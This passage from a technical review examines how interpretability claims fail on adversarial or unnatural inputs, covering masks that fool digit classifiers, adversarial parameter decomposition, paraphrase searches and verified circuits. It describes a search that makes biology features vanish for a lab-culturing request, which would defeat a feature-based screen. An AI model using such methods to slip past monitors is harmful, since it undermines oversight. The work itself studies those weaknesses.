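The formula is no longer exact once we drop the small terms. Suppose the score for a digit is $5(v_1^Tx)^2+0.1(v_2^Tx)^2$ and we keep only the first term. If an image matches both patterns, $v_1$ and $v_2$, with strength 1, the shortened formula gives 5 instead of 5.1. If it matches only $v_2$, the shortened formula gives 0 instead of 0.1 and misses the whole score. But the error never exceeds 0.1 for any image of length 1 or less, however strange. The shortened formula could still pick the wrong digit if two scores were nearly tied.

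Pearce and colleagues also used the patterns to attack the networks. For each of the top patterns, they calculated an image, or mask, that matches that pattern and none of the other top patterns, then added it to photographs of digits. Calculating the masks required no training and no runs of the network. Masks calculated from the patterns for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network mistook more of the other digits for 3s.

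In a network trained without added noise, some patterns emphasized pixels at the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. A mask limited to edge pixels active in fewer than 1% of the images also worked. Pearce and colleagues note that they could construct this mask by hand instead of optimizing it because the overfitting was visible in the patterns.

The masked images are unnatural and the network gets many of them wrong, but the algebra predicted these errors, so they support it, and the formula from which Pearce and colleagues calculated the mask remains exact. The errors do count against a looser description of the original pattern for the digit 3, which someone might say "detects 3s" because it resembles a 3. The mask activates the same pattern without resembling a 3, so that description is false as a claim about every input.

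Pearce and colleagues' analysis of language models depends more on data. In a six-layer transformer trained on simple stories, they examined a feature that becomes active after words like "not" and makes words like "good" more likely. Judging by the weights, it combines negation with negative sentiment, roughly as an AND gate would. But the gate's input and output features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activations. Pearce and colleagues list this as a limitation, since deeper models offer no obvious set of meaningful outputs to start from. They also kept only two patterns, whose combined activation correlated at 0.66 with the feature's own. The interaction weights are exact, but an unusual text could still produce activations that the features describe badly.

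### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues try to find the parts of a network in its weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, is meant to split the weights into pieces, only a few of which matter on any given input. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text dataset.

1. *Split the weights into simple pieces.* Each of the model's 24 weight matrices (leaving out those that convert tokens to activations and back) becomes a sum of rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece measures how strongly its input points in one direction and writes that amount in another direction. A remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact:

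$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^{T}+\Delta .$$

2. *Estimate which pieces matter.* A second network looks at the model's activations and gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. Training pushes these numbers down, so a piece keeps a high importance only if the output suffers without it. The remainder always has importance 0.

3. *Attack the pieces judged unimportant.* Each piece gets a mask, a number by which the method multiplies it:

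$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1 .$$

A piece with importance 1 always has a mask of 1, while a piece with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact). Gradient ascent finds the values $r_c$ that make the masked model's output differ as much as possible from the original's.

4. *Train against the attack.* The method adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates so that the output survives both these masks and random ones.

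Of the 38,912 pieces available, about 10,000 ended up in use, with an average of 205 at each position.

The method tests many combinations because removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both could look unimportant, even though removing only one shifts the score by 3.

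Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a spurious decomposition that passes the easier test. It has one component for each text in the training data, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is marked important only there. One more component makes the total equal the model's real weights. With everything marked unimportant removed, the output matches the model's perfectly on every training text, yet the components are just a lookup table, like the one the cross-layer transcoder learned for XOR. Restoring some of the components marked unimportant would expose this, because they would interfere with the text's own component.

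Researchers can also combine explanations that pass the stricter test. If one set of pieces explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together should reproduce both outputs. Without this property, explanations of individual texts might not combine into an explanation of the model.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes an earlier method that used only random masks in training. A search could then find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which also don't use an adversary.

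### How robust the pieces are

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the trained decomposition on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each, giving the search increasing numbers of steps. To illustrate each divergence, the last column shows the probability that the masked model would give a token if the original model were certain of it.

| Search steps | KL divergence | Probability left for a certain token |
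|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2% |
| 160 | 25.3 | 1 in 90 billion |
| 320 | 40.2 | 1 in 300 quadrillion |

The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so a uniform guess over them would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than that, even though the search could alter each piece only to the extent that it was unimportant according to the method. Random masks on random subsets of the matrices gave a divergence of only 0.24.

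### Searching over ablations is not searching over inputs

The word "adversarial" may suggest that the method looks for strange inputs. It doesn't. The texts come from the Pile, and the search changes only the masks. With a tolerance $\delta$ added, the requirement is

$$\forall x\in\mathcal{D},\ \forall r:\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x\mid W)\,\|\,f(x\mid W'(r))\big)\le\delta ,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data, $f(x\mid W)$ the model's output and $W'(r)$ the masked weights. The requirement covers every permitted ablation, but only on natural data.

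This leaves at least three questions open on an optimized input. One is whether the importance estimates are still correct. They come from a network trained on Pile text, so on a string of random tokens it might give low importance to a piece the model needs. To check, a researcher could estimate the importances again for that input alone. If a small set of pieces then reproduces the output, the estimator was wrong but the pieces may be fine.

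Another question is what happens to weights that matter only on inputs missing from the data. Training rewards low importance, so a mechanism that Pile text never activates can have zero importance throughout the data. The masking test doesn't require that mechanism to have its own piece. It could be spread over pieces that seem to do other things, or part of it could be in the remainder, which the method treats as unimportant by definition.

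The labels are also untested. A language model wrote each one, in about eight words, after seeing up to 30 Pile passages on which the piece mattered. A typical label is "fires on punctuation and symbols". An optimized string containing no punctuation or symbols might still make that piece important. This would refute the label as a universal claim, but the piece would still be one term in the sum.

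If every mask is 1, the pieces and the remainder add up to the original weights, so they give the original output on every input, including gibberish. But an input can refute the much more useful claim that a few hundred pieces are enough.

### The case against complete robustness

Bushnaq and colleagues would like their decomposition to be more robust, and they suspect that much more is achievable. But they don't think it should survive every possible combination of masks.

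Their main example is a network that contains more circuits than neurons and uses only some of them on any one input. The unused circuits share neurons with the others, so each adds a little noise to the output. This noise normally cancels, but a search over masks can remove the circuits whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up. To withstand this search, the decomposition would have to count the unused circuits as important. The description would then become very long because it would include circuits that, in Bushnaq and colleagues' view, the network isn't really using.

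They therefore want the search to find systematic faults, meaning masks that change the output on many inputs, and to ignore masks tuned to the noise on a single input. So in the test shown in the table, the search used the same choices for all 128 texts in the batch.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest a practical standard. As long as a decomposition withstands the ablations that people will actually make, on the inputs they care about, other failures may not matter. For example, someone might want to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing pieces that matter only in biological texts. The edited model should behave as before on other texts. Removing that particular set of pieces is very unlikely to line up the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, the edit would go wrong on that text but work nearly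 everywhere else.

In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the network with too many circuits. The inactive circuits are "*somewhat* involved" in computing the output, but their role matters only when very particular ablations are combined with very particular inputs. A description that omits them is mostly faithful and much shorter, and it predicts almost every case of interest. Bushnaq and colleagues think this trade-off is usually worth making.

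### A reader who wants a universal claim

The argument about rare cases is that a shorter description of the model is worth a few exceptions. That is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to edit the model, but it doesn't satisfy a reader who wants a guarantee that the pieces judged important reproduce the model's output, within a small tolerance, on every input.

The argument also relies on people rarely making the harmful ablations. An editor decides which pieces to remove and can avoid bad combinations. The reader instead claims that when the complete model runs on an input, the important pieces alone would have given the same output. The exceptions to this claim are inputs, which the researcher usually doesn't choose. To reassure the reader, we would need evidence that inputs on which the small contributions add up are rare too, and that nobody is searching for such inputs.

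The divergence of 40.2 doesn't refute the reader's claim either, because it comes from combinations of masks that may put the model in a state no input could produce. A decomposition could therefore fail the mask test and still be right about the intact model on every input. It could also pass the test on all of the Pile and fail on a string of random tokens.

On natural data, Bushnaq and colleagues kept every piece with an importance above zero and removed the rest. The average prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The outputs must therefore differ noticeably on some ordinary text, so with a strict tolerance, the universal claim about this decomposition already fails on natural inputs.

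Harmless noise is also unlikely to explain the results after 160 and 320 steps, because the search had to share its choices across 128 texts and couldn't tune them separately to the noise on each. Some of the damage may still be specific to that batch, which researchers could test by applying the same masks to new texts. If the divergence stayed high, the decomposition would have a systematic fault of the kind the method is supposed to prevent. If the divergence fell sharply, noise would be a more convincing explanation.

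Someone reading the weights can still make a claim that holds on every input by giving up brevity or, possibly, precision. A description that keeps all the pieces and the remainder is exact on every input, but it is as long as the original weights. Alternatively, someone could prove a bound on how much the omitted pieces can change the output. This bound would also hold on unnatural inputs, but it might be too loose to determine which token the model will output.

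## How far from natural data may a counterexample lie?

A claim about every input is hard to make both short and precise. A claim about the test data alone is safer, but it doesn't cover a test sentence with one word changed. Researchers can choose a scope in between, such as natural data and all inputs close to it. They then have to set a perturbation budget, which limits how far a search for counterexamples may move from a natural input.

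### One claim under four budgets

Whether a claim is true can depend on how far from natural data a counterexample may lie. The claim that the largest number gets more than half of the attention holds on all of the invented network's training lists, which each have four different numbers, but it fails on lists like 40, 40, 40, 41.

| What the search may do to a training list | Training lists from which it can reach a failure |
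|---|---|
| replace one number with any other | none |
| replace two numbers | about 18% |
| replace three numbers | all |
| move every number up or down by at most 1 | about 1 in 10,400 |

One replacement is never enough, because it leaves at least three different numbers and a failing list contains only two different numbers. Two replacements are enough if the list contains two consecutive numbers. For example, replacing 7 and 12 with 40 turns [7, 12, 40, 41] into [40, 40, 40, 41].

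The last row uses a different measure of distance, where the search can change all four numbers, but only slightly. It finds a failure only when it starts from four consecutive numbers, such as 38, 39, 40, 41, which becomes 39, 39, 39, 40. The list 7, 12, 40, 41 is far from any failure by this measure, because the nearest failing list is 24, 24, 24, 25, which requires changing the 7 by 17. Whether the claim holds "close to the training data" therefore depends on the measure as well as the distance.

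### Five ways to draw the line

The simplest budget is a norm ball, the set of all points within a distance $\epsilon$ of a natural input $x$:

$$B(x,\epsilon)=\{x' : \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon\}.$$

Under the maximum norm, a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an input contains every input that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ in each coordinate. For an image, the ball includes faint noise that nobody would notice, but it excludes some large changes that nobody would notice either. For example, shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is the largest change possible. This is a good reason not to define "natural" by such a ball. But a ball is easy to state and to check, and researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is faithful everywhere inside one.

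For text, a budget can restrict the search to replacing words with entries from a fixed list of synonyms. If ten words in a sentence have four synonyms each, the search can reach $5^{10}$ sentences, or about 9.8 million. Most will be readable, but the list is the same in every context. If it gives "shore" as a synonym of "bank", the search can produce a sentence about borrowing money from a shore. The search also can't express the same thought in a different word order.

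A likelihood threshold uses a language model as the judge. It accepts a text of $n$ tokens if the average surprise per token is low enough:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\le c .$$

The fluency reward of Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar is a soft version of this rule. A threshold excludes some real inputs, such as passwords, serial numbers and text in languages that the judging model predicts poorly. It can also admit gibberish. Suppose $c=3$ and each token of a random string has a loss of 12. Five copies of the string in a row would pass, with an average loss of only about 2.4 per token, because a model with induction heads predicts the repetitions almost perfectly. Raising $c$ to admit serial numbers would admit more gibberish too, so a researcher who uses a threshold should at least report how much natural data it rejects.

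Human judges can recognize a serial number as real and five copies of gibberish as strange, but their answers depend on the question they are asked. A sentence with a typo and an ordinary sentence on an unrelated topic both pass "Could a person have written this?", but the unrelated sentence would fail "Does this mean the same as the original?". Judges are too slow to rate every candidate in a search, so in practice they can only check the final ones.

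The fifth option is to search within the range of a generative model $G$, which turns a vector $z$ into an image or a text. The search changes $z$ instead of changing pixels or words, and the budget is

$$\{G(z) : \lVert z\rVert\le r\}.$$

Limiting counterexamples to images a generator can make allows large changes that look real, such as a face turning to the side. It excludes real inputs that the generator can't make and includes the generator's mistakes, such as hands with six fingers.

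### Sentences, embeddings and activations

A language model offers a search more than one place to look. It first converts each token into an embedding, which is a vector of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small), and its layers then turn the embeddings into further activations. A search can work at any of three levels:

- *Token sequences.* Every candidate is a text that someone could type, however strange.
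- *Embeddings.* The search may use any vectors. This makes it easier, because small steps along a gradient are possible, but GPT-2's vocabulary supplies only about 50,000 embeddings and almost every other vector matches no token. The midpoint between the embeddings of "someone" and "somebody" isn't a word.
- *Activations.* The search sets the network's internal state directly, including to values that no text and no set of embeddings would produce.

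Every state that some text produces is also available to a search over embeddings or activations, but the reverse isn't true. A tiny network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows the difference. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and adds them up with weights 0, 2 and 1:

$$(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3=x .$$

The claim "the output equals $h_3$" is true for every input, and $h_2$ is 0 for every input. A search over activations can set $h_2$ to 1 and find states where the output differs from $h_3$. At (1, 1, 1), for example, the output is 3 but $h_3$ is 1. Since no input produces this state, it refutes only a claim about all internal states.

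Researchers usually don't know which activation states an input can produce in a large network. If a mechanism claim fails at some activation state, that is a reason to look for a text that produces a similar state. The failure is not a counterexample to a claim about inputs until someone finds such a text.

### Synonyms and paraphrases in five model families

Ladner and Althoff tested how much interpretations change when text is reworded. They studied sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations, and transcoders, which reproduce a perceptron layer's output. For both, researchers label each feature and read the interpretation from the active features.

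The inputs were 1,000 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, of which 200 were for testing. In each sentence, the target was a content word with many dictionary meanings. Only words before the target changed, because these models read from left to right and later words can't affect the target's activations. There were three levels of change:

- *Minor.* A synonym from the WordNet dictionary replaces one content word.
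- *Medium.* Synonyms replace all content words before the target.
- *Major.* A language model rewrites the sentence but keeps the target.

The measure is the Jaccard index of the 20 most active features before the change ($A$) and after it ($B$):

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{s}{40-s},$$

where $s$ is the number of features in both sets. If ten features remain, $J$ is 0.33. Each cell of the table gives the average overlap over all layers, followed by the overlap in the worst layer.

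| Model | Stand-in | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.31 / 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.30 |
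| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.26 | 0.42 / 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 / 0.37 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.20 / 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that roughly eight or nine of the 20 features remain in the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, while 0.05 means that about two remain. Replacing all content words causes most of the loss of overlap, and a full rewrite adds little to it. Neither kind of stand-in is consistently more stable.

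These figures come from a search in activation space, not from the paraphrases themselves. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff ran all the variants through the network, recorded the target's activations and took the smallest box containing them. They then used gradient steps to search the box for the point with the lowest overlap. If two variants differ in all 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 layer, their box has $2^{768}$ corners, or about $10^{231}$, and only two of these are activations of actual sentences. The real paraphrases may therefore keep more features than the table shows.

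The same applies to the paper's most worrying example, the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online". In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features at "culture" concern biology. One permitted change is to replace "someone" with "somebody". A search of the resulting box found a point at which all four biology features had dropped out of the top eight. Someone who screens requests by these features would miss the danger at that point, but the sentence with "somebody" need not produce it.

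The paper's formal definition of the budget has a similar gap. For each word, it takes the convex hull of the synonyms' embeddings, which includes every mixture of "someone" and "somebody" as well as the words themselves. Anything a verifier proves for the whole hull also holds for the sentences in it, but a failure in the hull may not correspond to any sentence.

### When the network changes too

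Even a drop in overlap on a real paraphrase wouldn't show that the stand-in is unfaithful, because the network itself may compute something different on the paraphrase, and a faithful stand-in should then show different features. Ladner and Althoff report that the network's most likely next token changes on 21% of the minor paraphrases. They also describe the opposite case, an autoencoder that shows the same harmless features for every input. Its overlap would always be 1, but its interpretations would be worthless.

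They measured faithfulness by the largest error, in any coordinate, between the stand-in's output and the values it is supposed to reproduce. They searched for bad points to get a lower limit on this error and used a verifier to prove an upper limit. Both limits rose in the later layers of GPT-2, so the trend isn't just due to a weakness of the verifier. This is better evidence against the stand-ins than the overlap figures, although it too concerns points in the boxes.

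Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 to keep its errors small throughout a region cut the proven limit by about 90% on the paraphrase boxes. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. But only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in place, which Ladner and Althoff attribute to the network's own sensitivity.

They repeated the comparison with norm balls of fixed size, retraining an autoencoder for each radius. The table shows the median error limit the verifier could prove.

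| Radius | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 94.6 |

Which autoencoder looks better depends on the radius. The original has a lower limit than the retrained one at a radius of 0.01, but a higher limit at 0.05 and above. None of these balls is large enough to cover ordinary rewording. The median radius of the paraphrase boxes for layer 6 was 0.69 on the test sentences, nearly 70 times the smallest radius in the table. A correct result for a radius of 0.01 may therefore not apply to most sentences in which a synonym replaces a word.

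### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers also leave the natural range when they test a claim by editing activations. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Subspace patching copies only the part that lies along a chosen direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h' = h+\big(v^{T}h_{\text{source}}-v^{T}h\big)\,v .$$

A popular method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the direction $v$ until the patch changes the output in the desired way. If it succeeds, researchers often conclude that the network stores the variable in question along $v$.

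Makelov and colleagues showed how this can go wrong in their tiny network. Suppose that we patch from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$:

| What we copy | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the part along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches produce the output for $x=5$, but the direction in the last row combines $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, with $h_2$, which is always 0 in normal operation. Because $h_1$ differs between the two runs, the patch sets $h_2$ to 2, and the network then uses a connection that no input activates. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

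They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search to look for the direction that carries the order of the two names, first in a perceptron layer that the published circuit doesn't use. Patching along the learned direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, whereas patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also learned a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching along that direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the answer in most cases, and removing the ineffective part only lowered the reduction to 127.5%.

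Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, disagreed with this reading in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the removal test to $h_3$, which everyone accepts as the faithful direction in the tiny network. Part of that direction also has no effect on the output. When that part is removed, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejects $h_3$.

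This objection depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining vector at its original length, which is less than 1. They add that rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, would make matters worse, but in this example rescaling gives an output of exactly 5, so $h_3$ passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction in the tiny network affects the output and both patches reduce to it. With or without rescaling, the example is too small for the test to separate the two directions. In GPT-2, where a layer's output has 768 dimensions, the test did give clearly different results for the two locations.

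Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in the perceptron layer changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their own replication, the rate was 4% for that layer and 70% for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this, because a circuit usually has several parts that contribute to the same signal, so one part can account for half of the effect without changing any answers.

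The deeper disagreement is about what we can learn from an unnatural state. Wu and colleagues consider such effects facts about the network's geometry and would treat well-documented cases as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two signals that normally cancel, but they find this unlikely, partly because similar directions appear even after they replace the layer's weights with random numbers. This seems to be their best argument, since a direction that exists in random weights can't show what the network learned. Both views are compatible with concluding that the patch shows what the network can do in an imposed state, and that a mechanism claim needs further evidence that inputs ever produce that state.

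### Harmless and harmful departures

Rejecting every edit that leaves the natural range would rule out most of the usual evidence for circuits. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured three common techniques, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search, and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution. The reason is geometric. If the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

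Grant and colleagues distinguish departures from the natural distribution by their effects. A departure is harmless if the later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or sets up a change in behaviour that the test doesn't detect. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A change that cancels out when a layer adds up its inputs is harmless to a claim about the layer's output, but it can mislead someone making a claim about a single connection.

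A norm ball around the natural states doesn't separate harmless unreachable states from misleading ones. In the tiny network, the reachable states form the line $(x,0,x)$. Copying $h_3$ produces (1, 0, 5), which is unreachable because $h_1$ and $h_3$ differ, but harmless because the output ignores $h_1$. This state is 2.83 away from the line, while the misleading state (3, 2, 1) is only 2.45 away. A distance limit of 2.5 would therefore admit the misleading state and exclude the harmless one.

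In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) names this as a main obstacle to sorting them. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of a learned intervention with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. Learned directions often move the output further than the whole-state copy does. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median score of distributed alignment search was two to three times that of the whole-state copy. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained for the effect of the whole-state copy instead of the largest possible effect. The excess is therefore better evidence about the training objective than about where the network keeps a variable.

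Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs, as well as edits, can activate these unused routes. This matters because Makelov and colleagues define a dormant direction by its behaviour on a data distribution. No input can activate $h_2$ in the tiny network, but in GPT-2 a direction that is inactive on IOI prompts might respond to a string of random tokens. That string would then be a counterexample to a claim about every input, and a case of takeover by a part that is inactive on natural data.

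### Natural data change with use

Even a careful rule for naturalness can become outdated when people start using a model differently. Suppose researchers test a claim on encyclopedia articles, and people later use the model to read server logs. A long line of codes and timestamps was unusual input when the researchers made the claim but is now common. A likelihood threshold from a model trained on articles would still exclude it, and judges who have never seen a log might too.

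This doesn't make the original claim false if its reference data were named, but nobody can extend the claim to the new use without testing it again. A claim about "natural text" with no dataset or date is harder to assess, because its supporters and critics can each choose the period that suits them.

### What to report about the budget

Readers need to know where the search started, which space it moved in and how far it could go. Reporting the result for a larger distance limit also helps, since some readers may care about inputs slightly further away. The table lists these details for the attention claim and for the GPT-2 autoencoder that Ladner and Althoff tested.

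| Entry | Attention claim | GPT-2 autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reference inputs | lists of four different numbers from 0 to 63 | sentences from WikiText-2, each with a target word |
| Space searched | lists that someone could enter | activations |
| Limit | one number replaced | the smallest box around the activations of all one-synonym variants |
| Result | the largest number always gets more than half of the attention | the top-20 overlap falls to 0.27 in the worst layer |
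| Result for a larger budget | fails after two replacements, for example on 40, 40, 40, 41 | falls to 0.06 when synonyms replace all content words |
| Does a real input fail? | yes, with the larger budget | not established, because the search ended at points in the box |
| Does the network's own output change? | yes, to 40 on the failing list | yes, on 21% of the one-synonym variants |

If the limit is a likelihood threshold, the entry should also name the model that computes the likelihood. If it is a human judgement, the entry should give the question that the judges answered. If the search moved through embeddings or activations, the most useful addition is a text that reproduces the failure. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, that would mean running the one-synonym sentences themselves and reporting their overlap separately for the 79% on which the network's prediction stays the same.

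## What does it show if no counterexample is found?

Replacing one number in a training list never makes the attention claim fail. We know this from an argument that covers every possible replacement, but most networks are too complicated for such an argument. Researchers usually search for counterexamples instead, and if they find none, they still have to judge how strongly that supports the claim.

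### Two bounds on the worst mismatch

Let $M$ be the largest mismatch anywhere in the claimed domain. Any input $\hat{x}$ that a search tries gives a lower bound on $M$, because the worst input is at least as bad as $\hat{x}$. Only a proof gives an upper bound $U$:

$$m(\hat{x})\;\le\;M\;\le\;U .$$

If $m(\hat{x})$ exceeds the tolerance, the claim about every input is false. If $U$ is within the tolerance, the claim is true. If the tolerance lies between the two bounds, the question is open.

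For the attention claim about lists of four different numbers, the mismatch can be defined as the share of attention that goes to numbers other than the largest, with a tolerance of 50%. The largest mismatch a search finds might be 29%, on the list 7, 12, 40, 41. A quick proof might show that each smaller number has at most 0.4 times the weight of the largest. Together the three then have at most 1.2 times its weight, which is 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, of the attention. The worst case is therefore between 29% and 55%, and the claim remains undecided because the 50% tolerance lies within that range.

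The quick proof is loose because it allows all three smaller numbers to be one below the largest, which is impossible if they are all different. If they must differ, their weights are at most 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064, and the bound drops to 38%, which proves the claim. A better search would also have found 38%, on a list such as 38, 39, 40, 41.

A wide gap can therefore come from a weak search or a loose proof, and its width doesn't show which. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap in the language model GPT-2 medium. They tested whether an attention head still gives the most attention to the same token when all the embeddings in a prompt move slightly. Their method certified this in 41.1% of cases, while a search combining random samples with gradient steps failed to refute it in 90.9%. About half of the cases were neither certified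 nor refuted. The researchers attribute the gap to the approximations that make the calculation feasible, which would mean that the proof is loose. Even the 41.1% isn't strictly proven, because beyond the first layer the method relies on a sampled estimate of its own error, multiplied by a safety factor.

Readers can also easily mistake a failed proof for a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues examined two heads in GPT-2 small that the published IOI circuit lists as duplicate detectors. When embeddings could move by up to 0.0005, the method certified one head on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one. They describe this as a difference in robustness. But the second head had behaved as described on only 36 of the unmodified prompts, including the one that was certified. On the remaining 35, the missing certificate could mean either that the head's attention shifts somewhere within that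 range or only that the bound is loose. The regions are also tiny. Even a radius of 0.002 is at most 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region around one sentence contains no other sentence.

### How hard did the search try?

If lists may contain repeats, 252 of the 16,777,216 lists break the attention claim. Someone who tries 1,000 random lists has about a 1.5% chance of hitting one, and would need about 200,000 lists to raise the chance to 95%. A directed search is much faster. Someone could start from 7, 12, 30, 41, test every replacement of a single number, keep the one that gives the largest number in the list the least attention, and repeat. This reaches the counterexample 40, 40, 40, 41 in three rounds, after 756 trials. Finding no failure in about a thousand trials is therefore weak evidence for the claim if the lists were random, but much better evidence if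 the search was directed.

The directed search works because it tracks the attention as it falls from nearly 100% to 71%, 56% and finally 45%. With only a pass-or-fail result for each list, it would have had no guidance before the last round. Gradient searches also lack guidance when the mismatch is measured as yes or no, or when rounding makes it flat. For this reason, some defences against adversarial examples seemed sound only because they gave gradient searches no useful gradient, and other attacks then broke them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, add that training a model on the failures found by one search method generally protects it poorly against other methods.

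A report of "no counterexample" should therefore name the search method and give the number of starting points, steps and runs of the network. It should also show how the worst mismatch found grew with search effort. If that mismatch was still rising when the search stopped, as it was between 160 and 320 steps in the test of adversarial parameter decomposition, the true maximum is probably higher.

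The search also needs to be tested, which the researcher can do by running it on a claim known to be false, such as the attention claim with repeats allowed or an explanation with a deliberate mistake. If the search finds no counterexample to the false claim, then finding none to the real claim is only weak evidence for it.

### Circuits that a verifier has checked

Hadad, Katz and Bassan prove the upper bound for small image networks. Their definition of a robust circuit, given at the beginning of the report, requires it to stay within $\delta$ of the network at every point near some reference inputs. Existing verifiers can't check this directly, because they take a single network and ask whether any input in a region produces a forbidden output. Hadad and colleagues turn the comparison into that kind of question:

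1. Copy the circuit and set everything outside it to zero in the copy.
2. Feed the same image to the full network and to the copy, and treat the pair as one larger network that outputs both sets of scores.
3. Forbid any output in which the two scores for the correct class differ by more than $\delta$.
4. Ask the verifier whether any image in the region produces a forbidden output.

A "no" from the verifier proves that the circuit is robust in the region it checked, and a "yes" means that a failing image exists. The verifier ran out of time on between 1% and 5% of the circuits in the main comparison, so whether they are robust is still unknown.

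To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part after another. The provable version removes a part only if the verifier certifies what is left. The sampling version checks only the reference images themselves, three for each circuit. The verifier then tests the finished circuits from both versions. Each pair in the table gives the sampling version first and the provable version second.

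| Dataset | Parts in the network | Robust circuits | Mean circuit size | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 19.2% / 100% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 / 612 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 46.5% / 100% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 / 2,971 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 27.6% / 100% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 / 991 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 9.5% / 100% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

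The 100% figure follows from the algorithm's design. The experiment shows that robustness required only about three extra neurons on MNIST, and that circuits matching the network on natural images usually fail to match it on some image very close to a natural one. It doesn't show that searching for counterexamples is ineffective, because the sampling version never searches. A fairer comparison with the verifier would use a version that runs a gradient attack before each removal.

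The results also depend on the perturbation budget. On MNIST, 46% of the sampling circuits were robust when each pixel could change by 0.005, and none were when it could change by 0.05. Over the same range, the provable circuits grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8 of the network's 31, so at the larger budget they explain very little.

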